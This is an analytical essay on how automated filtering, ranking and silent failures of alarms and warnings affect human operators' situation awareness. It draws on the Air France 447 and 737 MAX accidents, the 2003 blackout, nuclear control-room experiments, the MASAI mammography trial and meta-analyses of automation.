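On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the Airbus A330 climbed and then stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. All 228 people on board died. The 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, describes how the stall warning behaved during the descent.

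The stall warning depends on vanes that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. A vane needs enough airflow to line up properly, so its reading is unreliable at very low speed. The designers therefore made the computers treat the angle of attack as invalid when all the measured airspeeds were below 60 knots. This was a reasonable way to avoid false stall warnings, since an airliner in ordinary flight never comes near that speed.

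Flight 447's angle of attack exceeded 40 degrees, which made the probes measure a much lower airspeed than the real one. The measured speeds fell below the limit, so the computers rejected the angle of attack as invalid. The stall warning, which was meant to report such extreme angles, therefore stopped after sounding continuously for 54 seconds. The aircraft was then at about 35,000 feet and falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.

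The pilot later pushed the nose down, which was the right direction for recovery. The angle of attack decreased, the measured speeds became valid again and the stall warning came back. To anyone relying on the warning, lowering the nose would have seemed to cause a stall.

The silence alone does not explain the accident. The aircraft was already stalled when the warning stopped, and the crew had not responded effectively during the 54 seconds it sounded. The BEA gave several other reasons why they never identified the stall, including gaps in their training. The BEA still recommended that regulators review how stall warnings work when measured speeds are very low.

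Under the FAA's standard, written six years before the accident, an automated system should indicate when data are missing, unreliable or invalid. On flight 447, the absence of a stall warning could mean either that the aircraft was not stalled or that the computers could not determine whether it was. A "stall warning unavailable" message would have distinguished these cases, although a crew already dealing with several alerts might not have read it. An engineer could also change the test for invalid data. An aircraft that was flying at high altitude a minute ago cannot be on the ground, so a very low speed reading should cast doubt on the speed measurement as well as on the angle of attack.

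### A feature nobody switched on: the 737 MAX

A filter can also fail before it applies any criteria if the software that should display an item is inactive. The Boeing 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack vanes, one on each side of the nose. Its "AOA Disagree" alert should appear on the pilots' displays when the vanes' readings differ by more than ten degrees for more than ten seconds.

Boeing intended the alert to be standard on every 737 MAX. But in the delivered software, it worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator that displays the angle of attack, which most airlines had not bought. According to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's 2020 final report on the aircraft, Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided the fix could wait for a later software update, and kept delivering aircraft without telling the airlines or the FAA.

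On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew with a replacement angle-of-attack vane that read about 21 degrees too high. Its reading differed from the other vane's by about twice the amount that should have triggered an alert, but no alert appeared. The crew reported the other problems they had noticed, and mechanics worked on those. The next morning the same aircraft took off as flight 610 and crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

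Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, listed the missing alert among nine contributing factors in its 2019 final report. Because the alert did not appear, the crew of the earlier flight could not report it, and the mechanics lacked a clue that would have pointed them to the vane. A more direct cause of the crash was MCAS, a flight-control function that repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to the one faulty vane. The alert would not have stopped it. Boeing maintained that the alert was not necessary for safe flight. That may be fair for pilots in the air, but it overlooks how mechanics could have used the alert on the ground.

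The way Boeing sold the option made the omission worse. Only pilots with the optional indicator had the alert, and they could already see the readings. Pilots without the indicator most needed the computer to report a disagreement, because they had no readings to compare. An airline could not have discovered the omission from ordinary flights, in which the alert would have stayed off anyway. To find it, somebody had to feed two different readings into a finished aircraft and check whether the message appeared.

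### Remove, dim or mark?

Designers can reduce clutter without removing anything, for example by dimming the less important items, as St. John and colleagues did on a naval display. Researchers have compared removal with other methods more directly in experiments with electronic maps.

In experiments by Wickens and colleagues, participants answered questions about two sets of geographical data. One experiment used air traffic, weather and terrain, and the other used troops, roads, rivers and terrain. The researchers laid one set over the other, put the two side by side at a small or a large size, highlighted one of them, or let participants declutter the map themselves. Highlighting generally helped, but decluttering the map took participants longer.

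Yeh and Wickens extended this work in 2001 with battlefield maps that contained five classes of information. They compared colour coding, brightness coding and a version that let participants remove whole classes from the map. Both kinds of coding helped people pick out the information they needed. Removing classes gave the clearest map, but the time people spent doing this offset the benefit.

Dimming information has an advantage over removing it when a question involves two kinds of information. In *The role of highlighting in visual search through maps* (Martens, Wickens and colleagues, 2004), people dispatched vehicles to destinations. One experiment varied the brightness of the vehicles, and another varied the brightness of the destinations. Some questions concerned only vehicles or only destinations, and others required people to compare the two. The researchers concluded that changes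 in brightness can declutter a map. People can still see roughly where dimmed destinations are, but they have to bring removed ones back before answering a question about them.

Moving information to a second display is another compromise, but it makes people look back and forth. Warden, Wickens and colleagues studied this trade-off in two experiments with maps in *Quantitative effects of overlay clutter and information access effort* (2024). Overlaying two sources makes it harder to concentrate on either one, which may cancel the time people save by not looking back and forth. The best arrangement therefore probably depends on how cluttered the combined map would be and how often the operator needs both sources.

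The results of the map studies favour marking and dimming over removal, but the studies test a mild kind of removal. Participants chose what to remove, knew they had removed it, and knew from the question they were given what to look for. The analyst has none of these advantages, since the filter chooses for her and nobody asks her about a report she has not seen. Map experiments measure how long people take to retrieve information they know is there, so they do not show how often people fail to retrieve information because they do not know it exists.

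### Suppressing alarms in a control room

Control-room studies come closer to Level 5, because there the computer decides what to leave out. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission report reviews several earlier ones, with mixed results:

- A Norwegian alarm system helped inexperienced students to diagnose some faults from static displays. When seven two-person crews used it in a dynamic simulation, removing about half of the alarms had little effect. These were the crews that detected far fewer events late in a scenario, and filtering did not help them.
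- Three operators who tried another filter liked it but performed no better with it.
- In an American study, suppressing the alarms that normally accompany a shutdown halved the number of unusual alarms that operators missed, compared with a typical tile display.
- A Japanese system kept the less important alarms on display and used colour to show priority. Nine crews of three were no quicker to identify the first fault with it, but in three of four scenarios they found a second fault significantly sooner.

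The Japanese result suggests that a designer can get some of the benefit of a filter without hiding alarms. But O'Hara and colleagues point out that many of these studies changed several features of the alarm system at once, so it is hard to know which feature caused the results. They designed their own experiment to separate the effects of the features.

Twelve professional operators from the Loviisa nuclear power station in Finland took part, in six crews of two. They averaged about ten years of control-room experience. Each crew worked through 16 scenarios in a full plant simulator at Halden in Norway, for a total of 96 trials. The scenarios lasted 30 to 45 minutes and ranged from a simple turbine shutdown to a ruptured tube in a steam generator.

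The researchers tested three degrees of alarm processing. In the baseline condition, the computer displayed every alarm. In the second, it removed nuisance alarms, such as those that reported only a component's status or lasted only a moment, which cut the number by about half. In the third, it also removed redundant alarms, such as a "high" level alarm when a "high-high" alarm was already on, which left about a quarter of the original number.

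The experiment also compared two ways of treating the alarms that the computer took out. With suppression, operators saw them only if they called up a supplementary display. With dynamic prioritisation, the computer moved them to separate, silent lists that stayed visible on other screens. The report uses the word "filtering" only for removing alarms so that operators cannot retrieve them, which the experiment did not test. On the Observe scale, suppression also counts as filtering, although operators can retrieve the missing items.

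Every crew detected the disturbances and dealt with them effectively. Plant performance, measured by an index, did not differ significantly in any comparison. The researchers measured situation awareness three times in each scenario with questions adapted from SAGAT, and any effect of the alarm design depended on when they asked. Crews' task performance and workload showed a few differences, most of which depended on the complexity of the scenario. The researchers ran many tests at the 10% significance level, so they expected some of these differences to be due to chance.

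The researchers considered whether a flaw in the experiment could have hidden real differences and rejected that explanation. They thought the alarm systems were all fairly well designed, and that the operators had plenty of other information and adapted how they gathered it to each design. This is plausible, since a crew that lacks an alarm can often see the same problem on a display of the plant. But six crews are a small sample, and when every crew succeeds, one design has little room to do better than another. The study gives no good evidence that suppression improves performance, and it can't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

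The operators' preferences were much clearer than their results.

| Alarm processing | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Nuisance alarms taken out | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Nuisance and redundant alarms taken out | 10 | 2 | 0 |

Nearly all of them also preferred suppression to the separate lists. They said the low-priority lists contained little of use, and they worried that someone might be distracted by one or read it by mistake. But they did not want the computer to eliminate any alarms completely, because they wanted to be able to call up the suppressed ones to check whether an alarm was genuine or to work out how a disturbance had developed.

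That safeguard may be weakest when a crew most needs it. The same operators disliked having alarms on pages they could not see, and most of them stopped scrolling through the lists when they got busy. Calling up suppressed alarms takes a similar effort, so during a complicated disturbance an alarm two keystrokes away may be little more useful than a deleted one.

The operators also opposed letting each other change the amount of processing during a shift. If one operator increased the suppression without a colleague knowing, the colleague might take the short list of alarms as a sign that little was wrong. The same could happen with the user-set filters at A3 on the SESAR scale.

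*Advanced Alarm Systems* (Brown, O'Hara and Higgins, 2000) drew on this research to revise the Commission's guidance for reviewing alarm systems. The most encouraging result for designers was that operators identified no important information that the computer had removed in any of the 16 scenarios. But with only 16 scenarios, even a random sample of disturbances would leave that result compatible with rules that remove something important in up to one disturbance in six. Plant experts also wrote the scenarios in advance, so the test could include only disturbances that somebody had thought of. One operator said he preferred the strongest processing only on the assumption that its logic was 100% correct.

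## What changes when the computer also ranks, or shows nothing at all?

At Level 6 the computer filters the data and ranks the remaining items by importance. An intelligence analyst with a long ranked list reads from the top until her time runs out, so her stopping point acts as a second filter.

### A threshold that moves with the workload

Suppose the analyst can read 100 items in a shift. She reads the top quarter when 400 arrive but only the top eighth when 800 arrive, although nobody has changed a setting. On the quieter day she would read an item that outranks 80% of the others, but on the busier day she would miss it.

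Suppose also that one item in 20 is relevant, and that the computer's scores for relevant and irrelevant items follow normal curves of equal width, centred two standard deviations apart. Her results then depend on the day's workload as follows.

| Items that arrive | Share she reads | Relevant items | Relevant items read | Relevant items unread | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 25% | 20 | 18 | 2 | 11% |
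| 800 | 12.5% | 40 | 30 | 10 | 25% |
| 1,600 | 6.25% | 80 | 46 | 34 | 42% |

When the number of items doubles from 400 to 800, the number of relevant items she misses rises from about two to about ten. Even if the extra 400 were all irrelevant, she would miss about four, because some would score highly enough to push relevant items out of her top 100. In an emergency, each item may also take longer to deal with, so she would have time for fewer and the score needed to reach her would rise further. If she had time for only 50 of the 800 items, she would miss 42% of the relevant ones.

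Ranking is still better than an unranked filter when there is too much to read. A Level 5 filter that passed the top-scoring quarter of items would show 200 on the 800-item day. If she read the first 100 to arrive, she would find about 18 relevant ones, compared with 30 from the ranked list.

The ranked list makes the unread items look less important than they are. At Level 5 she knows she has left unread 100 items that the computer marked as relevant. At Level 6 she stops at an item that looks minor, and everything below it has a lower score. The next 100 items contain five or six relevant ones on the 800-item day and fewer than two on the 400-item day. The program could show her how far the threshold had moved by displaying the score of the last item she read next to the usual score at that position.

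### What an order of importance adds and removes

Ranking adds a judgement of importance to the facts, so it helps the operator understand the situation as well as perceive it. A flight controller who sees the battery fault listed above the pump fault knows which to deal with first. This is most useful when she has little time or has never seen the two faults together.

The computer gives the order of the faults without the reasons for it. It may put the battery first because its voltage is further outside its limits. But if an engine burn that needs the pump is due in ten minutes, the controller would put the pump first. To rank the faults herself, she would have to think about what each one could lead to, which is the projection part of situation awareness. If the computer supplies the order, she may skip that step and not discover that her own order would have been different.

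At Level 6 of the NASA scale's decision column, Proud and colleagues have the computer display "why" it ranked the options as it did, but not at Level 7. The Observe column doesn't mention reasons at any level. A designer could therefore meet its Level 6 description with a ranked list that gives no reasons, and the controller could check the ranking only by working it out again.

Ranking can also hide patterns. Suppose the analyst works for a public health agency, and twelve clinics in one region each report a single patient with an unusual fever. The computer scores each report separately and gives it a low rank, because one patient with a fever is rarely important. If each report has a 10% chance of reaching her top 100, she has only about a one-in-three chance of seeing two or more of them. Someone who sorted the reports by region would see all twelve together. A program could search for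 such clusters too, but only if its designers had thought to group reports by region.

### The MASAI trial

A ranking can also determine how many people look at an item. In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether a computer could choose which mammograms needed a second radiologist.

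Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading, and later excluded 19 from the analysis. In the AI group, commercial software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

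According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of the examinations in the AI group went to a single reader, which explains nearly all of the reduction in work. Double reading takes 200 readings for every 100 women. If 90 of the women had one reader and ten had two, the total would be 110, a reduction of 45%. The trial reported 44%.

The researchers then waited two years to count the interval cancers, those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). The table combines them with detection rates from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, and the numbers of interval cancers from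 Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

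The increase in detection is well supported. Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with a plausible range of 9% to 51%. Some reports give lower figures because they use the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the interim detection rates as 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

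The result for interval cancers is weaker than AusDoc's headline suggests. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the plausible range runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers designed the trial to test for non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported reading did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that standard. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, notes that the 12% reduction was not statistically significant.

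Going by the published percentages, screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other, or nearly 80 more. Yet the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have come to light within two years. Radiologists might have found some of them at the next screening, in which case the AI helped find them earlier. Others might never have made anyone ill. The expert panel considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

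The higher sensitivity doesn't show how many women benefited, because finding any extra cancer at screening raises sensitivity, even if the cancer is harmless. With 93 interval cancers instead of 82, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Longer follow-up would give better evidence.

Other trials have found smaller gains. The systematic review reports that ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI replaced one of two radiologists, found 4% more cancers, with a plausible range of no change to 9% more. AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which a single radiologist read each mammogram, found 13.8% more with AI support. The review calculates an average across the three trials but advises against using it, because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

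MASAI is good evidence that a computer's ranking can help a hospital allocate its radiologists' attention. The system cut the number of readings by nearly half, with no sign that more cancers were missed. But the trial tested the risk scores and the marks together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the extra detection. At least one radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial is weak evidence for letting a computer dismiss low-risk images on its own.

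The hospital also avoided the problem of the moving threshold. A mammogram with a score of 10 gets two readers whether 400 or 800 women come for screening that week. When the workload grows, the hospital has to find more reading time or accept a delay, whereas an analyst working down a ranked list reads a smaller share of it.

MASAI's results are counts of cancers and readings, so they provide little evidence about the readers' awareness. A radiologist who knows that an image has a low score may search it less carefully. Similarly, readers in earlier experiments missed more of the cancers that an AI had not marked. Readers could miss more cancers in low-scoring images even if the overall detection rate rose, so researchers would have to examine those cancers separately to detect the loss.

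### When is it reasonable to show nothing?

Hiding all the data, as at Levels 7 and 8, can be sensible for functions that run too fast for a person to take part. Proud and colleagues give the example of shutting down a rocket engine when the computer predicts that it is about to fail catastrophically. The decision must be made within a fraction of a second, so the crew could not act on the engine's readings in time. Displaying those readings would also take up space that the crew could use for something they can control.

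But speed alone does not justify hiding the data. The notes to NASA's questionnaire say that if something happens during a launch that the software's designers did not foresee, people on the ground may not have time to find a solution. Designers therefore have to define the possible situations more completely than they would for a spacecraft in orbit. The notes give this difficulty as a reason for less automation during launch, even though launch functions came out as the most automated overall.

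Hiding everything is most reasonable when the designers understand the function well and a person could do nothing useful. Checking an engine's pressure against its limit may meet both conditions. Searching for slow propellant leaks doesn't, because the signs vary and the flight controller has hours to investigate. Even for the engine, the computer should store the readings, since engineers may want to know after the launch how close the pressure came to its limit.

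### What silence can mean

If a hidden function reports nothing, it may have checked the data and found no problem, or it may have stopped, lost its data or got stuck partway through.

An operator can sometimes tell from the length of a silence whether there is nothing to report or the alarm software has stopped. Suppose a control room normally gets six alarms an hour at random times, and there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the software has stopped. Ten quiet minutes mean very little, since they happen by chance 37% of the time. An hour without an alarm happens by chance about once in 400 times, so it raises the probability that the software has stopped to about 29%. After an hour and a half, the probability is about 89%.

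In a control room with one alarm a week, an hour of silence would leave the probability at about one in 1,000. So the calculation helps only where alarms are frequent, and only if the operator knows the usual rate and notices that they have stopped. Noticing is hard while working on something else, because nothing draws attention to the change.

### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003 a power failure affected parts of the north-eastern and midwestern United States and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. Some places in the United States had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces its start to Ohio, where the control-room computers of the utility FirstEnergy had stopped producing alarms.

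FirstEnergy's operators could call up their network's data on many separate screens, so nobody had designed the control room for Level 7 or 8. But no one could watch all those screens, so they depended on alarms to show them where to look.

The last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. The alarm software then got stuck while processing one event, and new data piled up behind it. The operators got no warning, because FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system. The rest of the system kept collecting accurate readings and sending them to neighbouring organisations. If the operators had known, they could have gone through the screens by hand, although this would have been slow.

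At 14:27 a high-voltage line that FirstEnergy shared with its neighbour, American Electric Power (AEP), switched itself off after touching a tree and then reconnected. AEP phoned five minutes later to ask about it. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm or log entry for the event, and he dismissed AEP's information as inaccurate or irrelevant to his system. The missing alarm left him uninformed and also gave him a reason to reject a correct report.

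The computer running the alarm software failed at 14:41. Its programs moved automatically to a backup, but the alarm program was still stuck, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Some screens then took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. Paper charts in the control room kept scrolling while their pens drew flat lines at the last valid reading. The Task Force found no indication that any operator noticed or reported the flat lines.

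FirstEnergy's computer staff knew the two machines had failed, because the system had paged them automatically. At 15:08 they restarted the first one. The startup checks showed that all the expected programs were running, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarms were still frozen. The staff had not told the operators about the failures and did not ask them whether the alarms were working again.

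Meanwhile, three of the FirstEnergy lines that carried power towards Cleveland touched trees and shut down, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The computer staff first heard about the alarm problem from an operator at 15:42, almost an hour and a half after the last alarm. They discussed a full restart with the operators, who decided against it because the network was already precarious and they would have had even less information while the system restarted. The failures began to spread rapidly at about 16:06.

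An entry in one operator's log complicates this account. It notes the loss of alarms beside the time 14:14, but investigators could not establish whether he wrote it then or added it later. They found no sign that he told other control-room staff, supervisors or the computer staff about the loss at the time.

The alarm failure was one of several causes. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force also blamed FirstEnergy for failing to cut back trees and for not understanding the weaknesses of its own network. A fourth group of causes concerned the regional organisations meant to help utilities detect trouble. One of them, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), also had a silent failure that day.

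MISO's state estimator combined measurements from across the region into a consistent picture of the network, and a second program used this picture to predict overloads. The state estimator normally ran every five minutes. Shortly after midday an analyst switched off the automatic schedule while he fixed an error. He then ran both programs successfully by hand, but this could not show whether the state estimator would run again five minutes later. He forgot to switch the schedule back on and went to lunch. Staff noticed at about 14:40 and switched it back on, but the state estimator still failed because it treated another line as in service after that line had shut down. They corrected this, and both programs were working by 15:41 and fully automatic by 16:04, about two minutes before the failures began to spread rapidly.

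### Would a "program functioning" flag have helped?

A flag like the one at Level 7 might have warned FirstEnergy's operators, depending on what triggered it. The table applies four possible designs to the events of that afternoon. FirstEnergy's operators had none of these flags on their screens, so the results are inferences from the official account.

| Condition for the flag to be on | After the alarms stopped at 14:14 | After the restart at 15:08 |
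|---|---|---|
| The computer is running | On until the computers failed | On |
| All expected programs are running | Probably on until the computers failed | On |
| The alarm program has finished checking new data in the past minute | Off by about 14:15 | Off |
| A test alarm has reached the operators' screens in the past five minutes | Off by about 14:20 | Off |

The first two designs would have made matters worse for much of the afternoon by confirming that the system was working when it was not. The startup checks at 15:08 gave the computer staff much the same false assurance. The NASA scale specifies only a flag that the program is functioning, which an engineer could reasonably take to mean any of the four designs.

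The third design tests whether the program is finishing its work, so it would have detected the stall, but it could still miss a break between the alarm program and the screen. The fourth tests the whole path, from a deliberately created fault to a message in front of the operator. However, a test every five minutes means 96 artificial alarms in an eight-hour shift, and operators might learn to ignore them. The computer could check for the test alarms itself and display only the time of the last successful test.

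Operators would then have to notice that the displayed time had stopped changing, and the flat lines on FirstEnergy's charts suggest they might not. A separate device that sounds a horn when a test fails would be harder to overlook. The device could also fail silently, but if each system is down for one hour in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will be down together for only one hour in a million. Designers can easily lose that independence, as happened when FirstEnergy's backup computer inherited the stuck program along with everything else. The horn would need its own hardware and software, and someone would have to test it regularly.

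The warning also has to reach the people who depend on the function. FirstEnergy's system sent automatic messages when its computers failed, but they went to the computer staff, who were trying to repair the machines and were not responsible for deciding how to run the power network.

With a good flag, the operators would have had about 45 minutes' warning before they lost the first of the three lines and more than 80 before they lost the third. That might have been enough time to check the screens by hand and take AEP's call seriously. According to the investigators' simulations, cutting off some customers around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have kept the next major line in service, although it might not have saved the third line. The operators would still have had to recognise the need for such a drastic step, and FirstEnergy did not routinely calculate what would happen if it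 lost another line.

A flag can only show operators that they should stop relying on the computer and look at the data themselves. FirstEnergy's operators could have done so, because the accurate readings were still on their screens. At Level 7, as NASA defines it, the operator can see only the flag, so if it goes out she has no readings to check.

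## Does situation awareness fall as more of the work is automated?

Researchers usually study this by giving people a computer that does part of a task, letting it work properly for a while and then making it fail. They compare versions that do more or less of the work. Many expect a computer that does more to improve results while it works but leave people less able to cope when it fails, because they have lost track of the situation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. One of their examples is a system that helps surgeons orient themselves during an operation. A version that does more should usually make surgeons faster and more accurate, but do more harm when it makes a mistake.

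### Leaving people part of the job

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people varying amounts of computer help with navigation decisions in a car. With more help, people were less aware of the situation and did worse once the help failed. Endsley and Kiris suggested that designers might avoid this trade-off by automating only part of a task, so that people stay involved enough to take over.

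Endsley and David Kaber then studied which parts of a job designers should automate. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), they divided a simulated control task into monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Thirty people tried different ways of sharing these functions with a computer, which failed several times.

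Results improved most when the computer carried out the actions, but people who had stopped carrying out actions themselves recovered worse from failures. When the computer selected the option, awareness was higher and workload was lower, although results improved only slightly. Awareness may have been higher because people who no longer have to choose have more time to look at what is going on. That benefit would disappear if they used the time for another task.

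In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) combined intermediate automation with adaptive automation, in which control passes back and forth between the person and the computer. Situation awareness again tended to be slightly higher with more automation. These experiments do not support a simple rule that awareness falls as automation increases.

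### Facts or instructions

A computer can help with a decision by supplying facts or by recommending an action. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder compared the two in 2001 with airline pilots in a realistic simulator. Ice can build up on an aircraft's wings or tail, and the right response depends on where it is. A status display showed where the ice was, and a command display showed how to respond. Both displays helped when they were right, but pilots did worse with a wrong display than with none, and the command display did more harm than the status display.

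In 2007, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman found a similar difference in a simulated military task, in which people matched targets with the units that could attack them. Wrong recommendations reduced the accuracy of people's decisions more than wrong information did. Someone who receives only information still has to work out what to do, and may notice an inconsistency while doing so.

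Slides from a 2021 National Academies event therefore suggest having computers support diagnosis instead of decisions, but warn that this reduces the benefits of automation as well as the harm from its failures. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that designers of AI decision aids often automate people's reasoning when they mean only to support it.

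Operators may find a filter's mistakes harder to notice than the errors these pilots faced. The pilots saw the wrong information and could compare it with how the aircraft was behaving, but a filter often errs by leaving information out, so the operator has nothing to compare. This weakens the case these results seem to make for automating the functions on the Observe scale, where a computer gathers and filters data without recommending actions.

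### Eighteen experiments together

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues, including Wickens, published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated than another if it did more of the same kind of work, or if it also took over a later step, such as choosing an action as well as analysing the data. These rules cannot rank every pair of systems. For example, if one computer filters heavily and leaves the decision to a person, while another shows everything and recommends an action, neither is clearly more automated.

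They measured the link between automation and each outcome with Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. Tau is +1 if the more automated version always scores higher, −1 if it always scores lower, and 0 if there is no consistent pattern.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
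| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts. The benefit during normal work is the best supported. The evidence on awareness is much weaker, because awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, was unaffected in four and rose in two, both by Endsley and Kaber. The average for awareness was just statistically significant in a test that looked only for a fall. In a test that also allowed for a rise, the probability of getting an average that far from zero by chance would have been about 10%.

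The awareness result is harder to interpret because few of the original papers reported effect sizes. The meta-analysis instead ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly and treated all other differences as ties, so a real effect in a small experiment could count as zero.

The meta-analysis also treated some errors as signs of low awareness, for example when people failed to respond because the automation had not alerted them. Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint about circular reasoning applies to these cases.

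The researchers also separately analyzed six experiments that compared helping people understand a situation with helping them choose an action. The trade-off was much stronger in these experiments, with a tau of +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. They concluded that people who may have to take over should keep some part in decisions and actions.

This finding is the one most often relevant to designers deciding what to automate, but the −0.90 is less reliable than it looks because it appears to come from only two of the six experiments, both by the same three researchers. The other four did not measure how people coped after a complete breakdown. The conclusion is still plausible because it agrees with the results on wrong recommendations.

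### Nuclear operators

Jamieson and Skraaning argued in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the results might not apply to professionals doing complicated work, since only four of the 18 experiments had used participants other than students. The meta-analysis recorded no effect on awareness in three of those four, and the fourth, Sarter and Schroeder's, supplied no data on it.

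Those results are weak evidence that professionals are unaffected. One of the experiments had six participants, and another had three for each version of the automation, so they could have detected only very large effects. Du, Niu and colleagues (2019) concluded that automation can impair even highly experienced operators in some respects (*Performance, workload, and situation awareness in manual and automation-aided rendezvous and docking*).

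Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested eight licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power station. The crews carried out test procedures on the system that relieves excess pressure, either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure. In each scenario a valve stuck open, a fault like the one at Three Mile Island.

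Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Neither the crews' workload nor their handling of the fault changed significantly. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex ones.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, mainly because the failure was in the valve and not in the computerised procedure. A working computer that helps people to manage faults could well improve their response to a stuck valve, but this would not show what happens when the computer itself stops or gives wrong advice.

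Skraaning and Jamieson answered in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that such a definition of failure is too narrow, citing three aviation incidents. They are right that real systems often go wrong because a sensor or some other part of the plant gives false input to a computer that is otherwise working. On Air France 447, the stall warning stopped because the computers followed their rule for invalid data. This is a reason for researchers to test a wider range of failures, but an experiment with a reliable procedure still does not test an unreliable one.

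The two sides also disagree about whether the experiment measured awareness. After each scenario, the operators filled in a questionnaire about which plant parameters were important. Wickens and colleagues object that people can know a parameter matters without knowing its current value. In the spacecraft example, the flight controller could correctly rate the propellant tank's pressure as important without knowing that it was falling. Because they answered after the scenario, the operators also had time to work out what had happened.

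This objection leaves the rise in awareness in doubt. The small number of crews could easily have hidden a fall, but it is a poor explanation for a significant rise.

The small sample makes the results that showed no difference less reliable. If more automation worsened the crews' handling of the fault by a moderate amount (half a standard deviation of the differences between conditions), a comparison of two conditions with eight crews would detect it only about a quarter of the time. The crews also met a stuck valve in every scenario, so after the first one they had reason to expect another. People generally handle later failures better than the first, and a crew in a real plant may face such a failure only once.

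Operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems when more of the work was automated. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not changed, while Wickens and colleagues thought they deserved more weight. Self-ratings are too unreliable a measure of awareness to settle the question, but they give designers a reason to find out what bothered the crews, who may have foreseen difficulties that did not arise in the scenarios.

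The experiment also did not measure performance during normal work, so it could not compare the benefits of automation with its drawbacks. Wickens and colleagues accept that whether the lumberjack effect applies to complex work is still an open question, which seems right. The nuclear study is a good reason not to treat the effect as a law, but it is weak evidence that professionals cope well when their automation fails.

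### Which results apply to the Observe scale?

Very few of these experiments changed only what a computer gathered or displayed. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013), for example, 12 pilots flew a simulator, watched lights and gauges, and dealt with targets on the ground. With partial automation, the computer found and identified each target and the pilot released the weapon. With full automation, the computer released the weapon too. Pilots responded faster to the lights and gauges with partial automation, even though they had more to do.

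Hancock argues that fully automating a task leaves people to monitor it, which they do poorly. His result supports leaving the pilot in charge of the weapon. But the computer did all the searching and identifying in both automated conditions, so comparing them cannot show what the pilots lost by not searching for themselves.

Researchers are still studying later steps. For instance, Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) compared two degrees of automation for a computer-based emergency procedure in a simulated nuclear plant.

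In *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, Clamann (2003) tested the automation of information gathering separately from that of other functions. Forty people with no experience of the work controlled simulated air traffic while monitoring a gauge. A control group had no automation. For each of the others, the computer took over one of four functions from time to time: gathering information, analysing it, making decisions or carrying them out. People controlled traffic significantly better while the computer was gathering information than while it was making decisions. Clamann studied performance and workload, so the experiment does not show how much people knew about the traffic.

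The alarm experiment with Finnish nuclear operators is the closest test of Level 5, and it found no clear effect on awareness. It was a mild test because the crews had other displays of the plant.

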